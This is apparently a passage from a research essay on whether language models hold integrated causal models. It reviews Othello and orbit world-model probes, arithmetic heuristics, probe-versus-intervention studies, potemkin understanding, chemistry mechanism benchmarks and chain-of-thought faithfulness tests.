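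One possible reply is that students have experience to connect their reading to. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes this point with the example of a cup that falls when someone pushes it. A language model has learned that "push" goes with "fall", but it has never pushed anything. Experience may well help a student understand what it means for a blanket or a gas to keep heat in. It helps less with infrared absorption, or with why eating chocolate doesn't cause people to win Nobel prizes, but people can understand those too.

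Language models' mistakes do not settle whether they have a causal model either. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to establish a cause, and every model tended to infer one anyway. However, psychologists developed this kind of test to study the same error in people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people with 25 language models and argue that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning.

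The argument is stronger if it concerns what a learner can do with the knowledge. A student who can work out the effect of carbon capture from a chapter that never mentions the technology is using a causal model, even if everything the student knows came from reading. The same standard can apply to a language model.

### What would refute the view

Supporters of this view have suggested what they would accept as evidence of causal understanding. Zečević and colleagues write that a test of real understanding would have a model solve a problem by induction, with no worked examples to imitate. Chi and colleagues would require the model to derive causal knowledge that was new to it. Akiba would require it to find the right structure in the numbers when the names gave no help.

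Language models have reasoned well about variables named with random letters, whose effects could not have been described in the training text. The strongest form of the conjecture, that every correct causal answer repeats a fact from that text, therefore looks wrong. This result doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which language models can reason from links stated in the question but have no connected model of the causes they learned about in training.

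That version is harder to test, because a supporter can always suspect that some document contained the answer, as Zečević and colleagues did with GPT-4. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* avoids much of this problem by further training existing language models on text descriptions of an invented world with known causes. The models learned individual causal mechanisms but struggled to combine them into new chains.

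## The view that models hold many local causal rules but no single model

A language model may learn the separate mechanisms of an invented world but struggle to chain them. It has then learned more than sentences, but it lacks a connected model. A third view holds that this is normal for language models. On this view, they contain many local rules, each of which correctly relates a cause to an effect within its own area, but nothing joins the rules into one account of a whole system.

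For example, a model might have three rules about global warming: burning more fuel makes the planet warmer, more carbon dioxide makes the planet warmer, and capture equipment keeps carbon dioxide out of the air. All three are true, and each is enough to answer questions about its own subject. But they conflict when the model is asked what would happen if people kept burning fuel and captured the carbon dioxide. The first rule suggests that warming would continue, while the other two suggest that it would nearly stop. None of the rules includes the fact that burning fuel warms the planet through carbon dioxide, so the model's answer may depend on which rule the question's wording triggers.

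This view resembles Andrea diSessa's account of learners' knowledge as being "in pieces". Researchers have to infer those pieces from learners' answers, but they can look inside a neural network, and that is where most of the evidence for this view comes from. Much of it concerns board games, sums and orbits, because researchers can only check a network for the correct model if they know exactly what that model is.

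### A game board inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers can copy or change these numbers, called activations, while the network runs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network that predicts legal moves in Othello, where players take turns to place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular move out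 of the four possible openings.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from the network's activations alone, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

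They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and ran the rest of the network. Over 1,000 positions, its predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors by the rules for the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06. After this intervention on a single square, the whole set of predicted moves changed to match, as one would expect from an integrated model of the board.

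The simplest probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly at first, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore miss information if it is trained to detect it in the wrong form.

Other researchers later traced how the network works out the board and found many narrow rules. For example, one neuron, a single number in the activations, follows a rule that is roughly "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's." This neuron covers only one small part of the board, whereas a person who understood flipping would use the same reasoning anywhere. The rule is also sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The researchers' best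 guess was that the network relies on many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact method.

The network's design may force it to rely on many local rules. A person would update the board after every move, but a network with eight layers cannot work through a 50-move game one step at a time. A system that wrote down the board after each move would not have this limitation.

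The two findings are compatible because the network has one integrated description of the board, which it uses to choose moves, and many separate rules for producing that description.

The description may also be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello networks to report the whole board. The networks often reported the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. A network trained only to predict legal moves does not need to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. Even so, learning to predict moves had taught the networks something about boards that they could reuse. One network learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network of the same design without training on move prediction.

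### Arithmetic by many rules at once

Othello could be a special case, because narrow rules suit a small board. Arithmetic is a harder test of the view, because it has a short general method that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open language models answer questions such as 226 − 68.

They replaced activations with those from a different arithmetic problem, one part of the network at a time, to see which parts affected the answer. In Meta's Llama 3, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of performance. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Most of these responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others were active for patterns such as an even first number. The researchers could sort 91% of the most important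 neurons into types like these.

A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose that three rules apply to 226 − 68:

- the answer is between 150 and 180;
- the last digits are 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 8;
- the answer is between 130 and 165.

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 as possible answers, and the third leaves only 158. No rule contains a method for subtraction. In the real network, each rule raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

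Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted those neurons' rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on sums that didn't fit it. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. When the researchers switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much more. In another model, Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

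On the sums that Llama 3 got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the right answer less total support than on the sums it got right, even though slightly more neurons applied on average. A lack of applicable rules therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors.

These results apply to models that answer immediately. The models also treat a number such as 226 as one symbol instead of three digits, which makes the method children learn hard to use. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read separate digits might work differently, and that their own categories reflect patterns people find easy to recognise.

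### Where the comparison with learners fails

The rules in these networks are often much narrower than diSessa's. People can apply the idea that closer means stronger to anything from a fire to the seasons, while the Othello rule covers four squares.

The networks also combine far more rules for each answer than students do. Someone who explains summer by the earth's distance from the sun may be relying on a single idea, and so gets the answer wrong. Llama 3 adds up the effects of many neurons, so crude rules can together give the right answer nearly every time. Fragmented knowledge tends to make students' answers inconsistent, but a network with fragmented knowledge may answer very consistently until a question falls outside what its rules cover.

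Students may eventually replace their separate ideas with a general theory. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in copies of Pythia saved during training. They found that the rules built up gradually and were the main source of correct answers at every stage they examined. They saw no sign of a general method taking over.

### A network that predicts orbits

The orbit study is closer to a question about causes. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next positions of the planets almost perfectly. In the simulation, the planets moved as they did because of gravity, which follows Newton's law:

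$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between the sun and a planet, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report the force. The researchers gave it some, and its predictions for other cases were poor. They then had a computer search for a formula that matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

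$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

in which distance plays no part. A simple method with access to the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applies a different law to each sample. The evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law is strong, but the evidence for several separate laws is weaker. The five samples were random draws from the same test set, and a search for formulas can also give a different result each time if the predictions fit no simple formula.

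They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, though the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces. All three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have been like the children who knew that the earth moves but didn't use this to explain night.

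A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol instead of using ordinary numbers, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out the distances it needed to calculate forces.

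Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with some random noise added to stop small errors from building up. They then used probes to look for two kinds of information. The figures below are $R^2$ values, which equal 1 when a probe recovers the quantity perfectly:

| Positions the network could see | Shape of the orbit | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
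| Last two | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long record, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. This complicates the choice between one causal model and many local rules, because an ellipse is a single description that fits every orbit but contains no causes. Unlike a law of force, it can't be used to predict where the planet would go if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Yet the network with the longer record predicted more accurately, so comparing the two networks by accuracy alone would have favored the one with less causal information.

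### Information that is present but not used

Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which show what information the activations contain but not whether the network uses it. A statistician might work out which days were rainy from a shop's records of umbrella sales, even if nobody in the shop uses the records that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, notes that activations can likewise contain information left over from earlier steps that later steps never use.

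A network computes its activations from its input, so a powerful enough probe may be able to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. An Othello board, for instance, follows entirely from the list of moves. Li and colleagues' probes did much worse on an untrained network, which is evidence against this explanation of their results. But such a comparison can't show that the network uses the information a probe recovers. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites research in which probes recovered properties that a model did not need for its task.

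To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. A simple probe calculates a score from the activations $h$ using a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights define a direction, and the score depends on how far the activations lie along it. If $v$ is that direction scaled to length 1, researchers can erase the information, or push the activations further along by an amount $\lambda$:

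$$\text{erase: } h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{push: } h + \lambda v$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports, from experiments that erase information inside a model, that how well a probe works need not match how much the information matters to the task. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training on four kinds of task. Probes could recover the right answer almost perfectly from the first point onward, although the largest model's own answers were still close to guesswork at that first point. Pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, made the answers worse in four, and improved them in one. This was a single small change at one place in the network, so it doesn't prove that the models made no use of the information.

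*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in the middle layers of networks that count objects in images. Replacing activations there changed the network's count, though probes could recover little about it from those activations. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, applied these methods to causal questions. They used 80 questions with information that contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight language models answered between 35% and 53% correctly, where guessing would give about half. Yet probes recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time. The researchers then changed the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, near the end of the network:

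| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Erase the direction that carries the answer | The difference between the model's responses to a question and its reverse shrank by 96% |
| Push along that direction | Accuracy rose by 2.5 points at most |
| Replace all the activations at the last word with those from a matching commonsense question | 57% of 42 wrong answers became right |

The first two results can both be true, just as removing a car's spark plugs will stop it but fitting extra ones won't make it go faster. The third is harder to interpret because activations so late in the network may already contain the finished answer to the other question.

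Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question. It scored 26% when asked yes or no whether one thing caused another, and 99% when asked to choose between two arrows. This fits the local-rules view, since the model seems to have had both the story's link and the commonsense one available and to have used one or the other depending on the form of the question. But the probes were sensitive to wording too, and those trained on one wording were right only 67% of the time, on average, on questions in another. Each question was also about a single link, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could combine several.

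### What the view predicts

If language models have only local rules, they should do well on single links and worse on chains. But some decline is normal, because a reasoner who gets each link right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all three links of a chain right only $0.95^3$, or about 86%, of the time. Only a larger drop suggests a problem with joining the links.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a failure of this sort, in which language models know two facts but can't combine them in unfamiliar cases. It attributes the failure to a mismatch between layers. Roughly, the network has the result of the first step, but not in a form it can use for the second. The models could already use each fact to answer separate questions, so teaching them more facts would not necessarily help.

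The view also predicts trouble when an intervention breaks a link. Take the chain from fuel to carbon dioxide to trapped heat to temperature. It has three links, and six pairs in which one variable comes before another. Any of the links could be intact or broken, which makes eight combinations. A system with a separate rule for every case would therefore need

$$6 \times 2^3 = 48$$

rules to say whether each variable still affects each later one. A chain of ten links would need 56,320. A system that can follow links needs only the links themselves and a way of following them. One that depends on separate rules will probably have learned the common cases, such as all the links being intact, and will be unreliable on the rest. It may also get the direction of an effect right but not its size, as language models sometimes do in invented physics.

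Yet a system with all 48 rules would answer all these questions correctly, so a test made up of them could not distinguish it from a system with an integrated model. A system might also have a few general rules and many special ones. The forum post *The Heuristics Hypothesis* argues that networks have only simple rules, but that the output of one rule becomes the input of others, and that networks handle new cases by combining rules in new ways. If the rules are causal and can combine freely, they amount to an integrated model, so the important question is how widely they combine.

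Some networks combine information in more organised ways than the phrase "a collection of rules" suggests. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents the best future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

A more direct test for an integrated model is to change one link and see whether all the answers that depend on it change too. Li and colleagues did something similar when they altered one square and the set of legal moves changed to match. For causal questions, researchers can make such a change more easily in a graph that the language model has written out. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B drew up a causal graph from a description and then used it to answer a question. Altering the graph's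 content affected the answers, and when the model produced a valid graph, its answer agreed with that graph 98.7% of the time. A language model that holds only scattered rules might therefore still reason from a connected causal model if it writes one down first.

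## Whether a well-linked explanation shows a model in use

Most AI answers are prose without an explicit causal graph, and the three views disagree about how much evidence well-linked prose provides for a causal model. People who take reliable answers as evidence of a causal model would count a good explanation in its favour, provided the system also answers other questions well. On the parrot view, a full causal chain is what a system trained on textbooks would repeat. On the local-rules view, the rules that produce a good explanation may play no part when someone asks the system what would happen after a change.

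### From linked text to linked knowledge

A teacher who places an essay at a high level infers that the links in the essay are also in the student's head. Some evidence supports this inference for students. The concepts and connections in the global warming essays explained 33% of the variance in scores on a separate test.

Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for AI systems, though the basic design would be simple. Researchers would ask many systems to explain the same event, count the links in each explanation, give each system a separate test, and check how well the link counts predicted the test scores.

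Most current systems would probably write a well-linked account of global warming, and if every essay reaches the top level, the levels can't be used to predict anything. AI systems are also less independent of one another than the 178 students were, because many share a base model or much of their training text. A better study might test one system on many topics, including obscure ones, to see whether the system predicts the effects of changes more accurately on the topics it explains well.

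The closest published result is about the reasoning that models write before answering exam-style questions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three measures of overlap, which need no intervention, with a measure of causal effect in five small open models. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so reasoning that scored well on overlap was at most slightly more likely to have a large effect. These measures don't count causal links, so the result is only a hint about what a study of explanations would find.

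### Writing at a chosen level

A language model can also write at a requested level, for at least some levels. In *An LLM-Based Framework for Simulating, Classifying, and Correcting Students’ Programming Knowledge*, Zhang, Meshram and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 imitation student answers about a short program that adds up even Fibonacci numbers, requesting 25 at each of four SOLO levels. One researcher checked whether each answer matched the requested level. The definitions below refer to loops, which repeat instructions, and conditionals, which run instructions only if something is true.

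| Level requested | What the researchers meant by it | Answers that matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestructural | Wrong answer, no grasp of loops and conditionals | 15 of 25 |
| Unistructural | Right answer, but unclear about the program's purpose and what its loops and conditionals do | 22 of 25 |
| Multistructural | Right answer and a grasp of loops and conditionals, but only a partial idea of the program's purpose | 0 of 25 |
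| Relational | Right answer and a full understanding of the program | 25 of 25 |

GPT-4o's zero doesn't show that it can't write an unconnected list. "Multistructural" usually means several unconnected points, as in *ToST* (2026), but Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imitate a subtler case, a student who understands the parts but only half understands the whole.

GPT-4o could have earned its perfect score at the relational level by rewording its instructions, which told it what the program was for and how it worked. In a later step, the researchers left that description out and asked GPT-4o to raise ten weaker answers to the relational level. All ten passed, although the instructions still included real student answers from each level.

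All 100 answers came from GPT-4o, which had the same knowledge of the program each time, so the differences in level came from the request. Students can also write below their ability, but a student who doesn't see how the parts of a program fit together usually can't write a relational answer on request, so a relational answer is evidence that the student understands the program. GPT-4o may well have understood such a short program, but its ability to write at the relational level on request isn't much evidence either way.

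This also makes it risky to compare AI systems by the levels of their ordinary answers. A system trained to be brief might list five causes of global warming, while another writes three paragraphs of connected explanation. Asking both for a fully connected explanation might remove the difference.

A system could produce many correct links without knowing which causes act on which. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether language models could tell when one statement explains another, and found that they relied heavily on how similar the two statements were. Larger models recognised more of the genuine explanations but also accepted more false ones that shared vocabulary or concepts. A model that relied on similarity when writing would often be right to put "because" between two textbook sentences about carbon dioxide and heat, since sentences on the same subject often describe a cause and its effect.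 However, the test was about judging explanations, and models may not write them in the same way.

### Correct definitions and failed examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why an answer that shows understanding in a person may not show it in an AI system. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out the usual misunderstandings.

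They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let $X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation $f$ labels each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, a keystone $S$ is a smallest set of items for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

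A person who gets every item in the keystone right must have interpreted the concept correctly. This guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$, so a language model with an interpretation that no person would hold could get every keystone item right and still get other items wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

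They tested seven language models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each concept was a correct definition, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly in three ways:

- Classifying: is this text an example of the concept?
- Generating: write an example that meets certain conditions, such as a theme or a required word.
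- Editing: change a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

For classification, the published rates are twice the share of wrong answers, so that 1 stands for guessing. The table gives the plain share of wrong answers on all three tasks:

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
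| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Results varied more than the overall figures show. Claude made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini and Qwen failed every game-theory generation task that counted. Those tasks had demanding conditions, such as filling a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake while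 filling in the table.

To find out whether models had consistent but mistaken ideas, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, while the rate for the reasoning models was below 2% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both their own answers and versions with a deliberate error. o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones 33% of the time, slightly more than the average of 31%. A model may therefore recognise its own examples reliably but grade its own answers badly.

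The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The physics graduates who could state Archimedes' principle without knowing where the upward force comes from are a similar case. The post also criticises the lack of human results for comparison, the doubling of some error rates, and the use of posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" as examples of psychological biases. The doubling is confusing, but the post wrongly halves the generating and editing rates too, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

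The missing human results matter most, because the argument depends on AI systems making mistakes that people who know the definition would not make. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of such mistakes, but they chose the examples to illustrate the point. When they required some correct classifications as well as a definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that memorised definitions explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show how people would perform. Some earlier evidence points the other way. *Interview with the Chatbot* (2023) found striking similarities between chatbots' and learners' explanations of chemistry.

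No one seems to have repeated the test on newer models. The closest study is *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), in which 11 language models often gave polished reasoning about familiar logic puzzles but rarely adjusted it when the researchers changed a puzzle slightly.

The study asked models for definitions, which are much shorter than causal explanations, and none of its three tasks asked them to predict the effect of an intervention. But it does show that a system can state something correctly and then fail to use it, so a good explanation alone doesn't establish that the system has a working causal model.

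### Scoring a reaction mechanism one step at a time

Organic chemistry allows a stricter test of explanations, because chemists know the steps of many reactions. A reaction mechanism is a causal chain of steps that turns the starting molecules into intermediates and then into the final product. For *oMeBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 196 reactions, with 858 steps in total, from textbooks and databases and had chemists check them.

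For each step, a language model has to choose one of 30 types, such as a proton transfer, and give the resulting molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as lines of text. A program lines up the model's steps with the correct ones, allowing for missing and extra steps. If $w_k$ is the weight of step $k$, with all the weights adding up to 1, the partial-credit score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k \,\sigma_k\, m_k$$

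where $m_k$ is 1 if the step type is right and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma_k$ measures how similar the model's molecule is to the correct one, counting as zero below a threshold. A right molecule with the wrong type of step earns nothing.

| Model | Valid notation | Overall score | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 37.9 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 29.1 | 51.8 | 26.5 | 10.0 |
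| o3 | 90.8 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 26.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.0 | 17.9 | 33.9 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

About nine in ten molecules from the four best models in the table were valid SMILES, but much less of the chemistry was right. One model reached the correct product through implausible steps. It moved a hydrogen atom where a bond should have broken, then added an unfounded flow of electrons to compensate. A grader who checked only the product would have given it full marks. Skipped steps made up 20.8% of Gemini's errors.

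Students do this too. Smith notes in *Priority and Selectivity Rules To Help Students Predict Organic Reaction Mechanisms* that many students memorise mechanisms, or use what they know about the product to make up one that "works". *Investigation into the Impact of Online Learning and the Pandemic* cites research in which students focused on the product and neglected the process.

Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the notation. Invalid or inconsistent SMILES accounted for 35.4% of Gemini's errors. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The model wrote the right product for every question about one simple kind of substitution, but for only 18% of those about a reaction that needed more changes to the SMILES string. A chemist who had to write every intermediate in SMILES without drawing it would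 probably make mistakes too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

A high score would be harder to interpret than a low one, because many of the reactions are standard textbook examples and a model could earn full marks by recalling the steps. Xu and colleagues found that scores rose when they showed models three similar solved reactions, and rose substantially when they trained small models on 2,508 such reactions. But they had made those reactions by varying the side groups on general templates, drawn largely from the same reactions as the test. The improvement may therefore come mostly from seeing nearly the same mechanism in advance.

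### Changing the written reasoning

The tests so far compare an explanation with a correct answer. Another approach is to change the explanation and see whether the system's conclusion changes. Fu, Bao and colleagues did this in *Correlation or Causation* (2025) with the steps that language models write before answering maths and logic questions. They replaced the steps with random ones, kept the question the same, and measured how far accuracy fell.

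GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers fell from 81.6% to 4.0% without written steps, so its answers depended almost entirely on them. Its accuracy at adding nine-digit numbers fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%. The steps it wrote for addition may have looked just as convincing, but its answers barely depended on them.

In a separate change, the researchers kept the steps and added a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The two tests together give four possible results, shown here with how often each occurred across five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, on six tasks each:

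| Random steps lower accuracy | A wrong hint lowers accuracy | How Fu and colleagues interpret it | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The answer comes from the written steps | 30% | 63% |
| No | Yes | The steps justify an answer reached another way | 20% | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two | 23% | 30% |
| No | No | The model has memorised the answer | 27% | 3% |

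The last interpretation goes too far. A network can do a sum without writing any steps, as Llama 3 does with its many arithmetic rules, and a person who has already worked out an answer should ignore nonsensical steps. If a system gives the same answer when the steps are random, it didn't need those steps, but the test doesn't show how it got the answer.

The categories also depend on the size of the test. On a logic test with 204 questions, random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, which the researchers counted as no effect. They counted a drop of 6.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 on a 600-question test as an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns of a related problem in experiments that alter a model's activations to see whether its explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, the information may still have reached it by a route the experiment didn't disturb.

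Distillation, a common training method, teaches a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Fu and colleagues compared a distilled model with an ordinary one built from the same base. The distilled model was more accurate, at 84% against 76%, but each model's answers depended on its written steps in three of the six tasks. A model can therefore learn to write better reasoning without depending on it more.

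By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers raised the number of tasks in that category from one to four in a small model. However, the average effect of random steps fell from 61% of the largest possible drop to 59%. The improvement came mainly from the model learning to ignore wrong hints.

A system can depend on written steps without having a causal model. GPT-4 may multiply correctly by following a procedure it has seen many times, and a system could follow a false explanation of global warming just as faithfully. But if changing an explanation changes none of a system's predictions, the explanation is poor evidence of how the system makes them.

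### Three questions after a good answer

Suppose an AI system explains recent global warming like this:

> Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide. Clearing forests also leaves more of it in the air, because trees absorb it as they grow. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light heading to space, so the Earth loses heat more slowly and warms.

This invented answer reaches the top level of the rubric for the student essays, and it includes part of the infrared step that Ranney and Clark found missing from people's explanations. A tester could follow it with three questions about interventions:

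| Question | What follows from the explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Capture: if equipment caught all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, would further burning add much to the warming? | No, because burning acts through carbon dioxide. |
| Mirrors: if mirrors in space cooled the Earth by one degree, would the carbon dioxide in the air fall by much? | No, because temperature comes after carbon dioxide in the chain. |
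| Infrared: if carbon dioxide let infrared light through, would clearing forests still warm the Earth by adding carbon dioxide to the air? | No, because carbon dioxide would no longer trap heat. |

A fuller model would add a small fall in carbon dioxide in the mirrors case, because cooler seawater absorbs more of the gas.

Some of the possible patterns of replies point to different problems:

| Replies | Most likely meaning |
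| --- | --- |
| All three right | The system can use the links in its explanation to make predictions. |
| Only capture right | It has recalled a case that people often discuss. |
| Only mirrors wrong | It treats cause and effect as a correlation that works in both directions. |
| Only infrared wrong | It has a working chain for fuel but hasn't connected forests to it. |
| Only capture wrong | It knows the links, but a separate rule that burning fuel warms the planet has overridden them. |
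| All three wrong | It has repeated an explanation that it can't use, or has misunderstood the questions. |

The correct answer to every question is "no", so a system that always says no would get full marks. A real test would need some questions where the answer is yes, such as whether clearing forests would still cause warming if people captured all the carbon dioxide from fuel. Even with a balanced set, a system that guessed would have a one in eight chance of getting all of three yes-or-no questions right. With ten questions, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

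The tester should also ask for reasons. A system might say that capture would make little difference because fires heat the air directly, and give the same reason when asked about burning fuel in a world where carbon dioxide let infrared light through. Its answers would be wrong but consistent, like Veronica's answers about people living inside the earth. The system might have an integrated causal model different from the one in its explanation.

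A system that can see its explanation while it answers questions may only need to read the links from the text and reason from them. Language models can do this even when the variable names are meaningless. If the tester asks the questions in a new conversation, the system has to supply the links itself.

The tester could then change the explanation, as Fu and colleagues did, but with one false link instead of random text, such as the claim that burning fuel warms the Earth mainly through the heat of the fires. If the system now answers that carbon capture would make little difference, its prediction depends on the text. If it points out the mistake and gives its original answer, it must be drawing on something other than the altered explanation, which could be a causal model or a remembered fact about carbon dioxide.

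## Whether tests made for students mean the same for AI systems

The questions about capture, mirrors and infrared are new, so nobody knows how well people's answers reflect their understanding. Researchers have checked this for concept inventories, which physics teachers have used for decades, by comparing the results with interviews and other measures. That history makes inventories appealing as a ready-made test for AI systems, but all of the checks involved people, and an inventory relies on people making a few known mistakes.

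*Model Analysis*, a method for interpreting students' results on the Force Concept Inventory, relies heavily on inferring what students think from the options they pick. Five of the inventory's questions are about whether motion needs a force. If a student picks certain options, the analyst concludes that the student thinks it does. Other options count as signs of Newton's physics, and the rest as signs of a "null" model, which fits neither idea.

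The wrong options also affect what a right answer means, because they attract students who hold the misconception. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* points out that students may ignore an option that matches nothing they believe, and so reach the right answer by elimination.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that someone who understands force picks the right option 95% of the time, and a student who believes in impetus picks it only 10% of the time. A machine that doesn't understand force may not be drawn to impetus either. If it can rule out three of the five options from their wording and guesses between the other two, it will be right 50% of the time. A right answer is then more likely to come from understanding than from the lack of it by a factor of

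$$\frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5 \ \text{ for the student,} \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.50} = 1.9 \ \text{ for the machine.}$$

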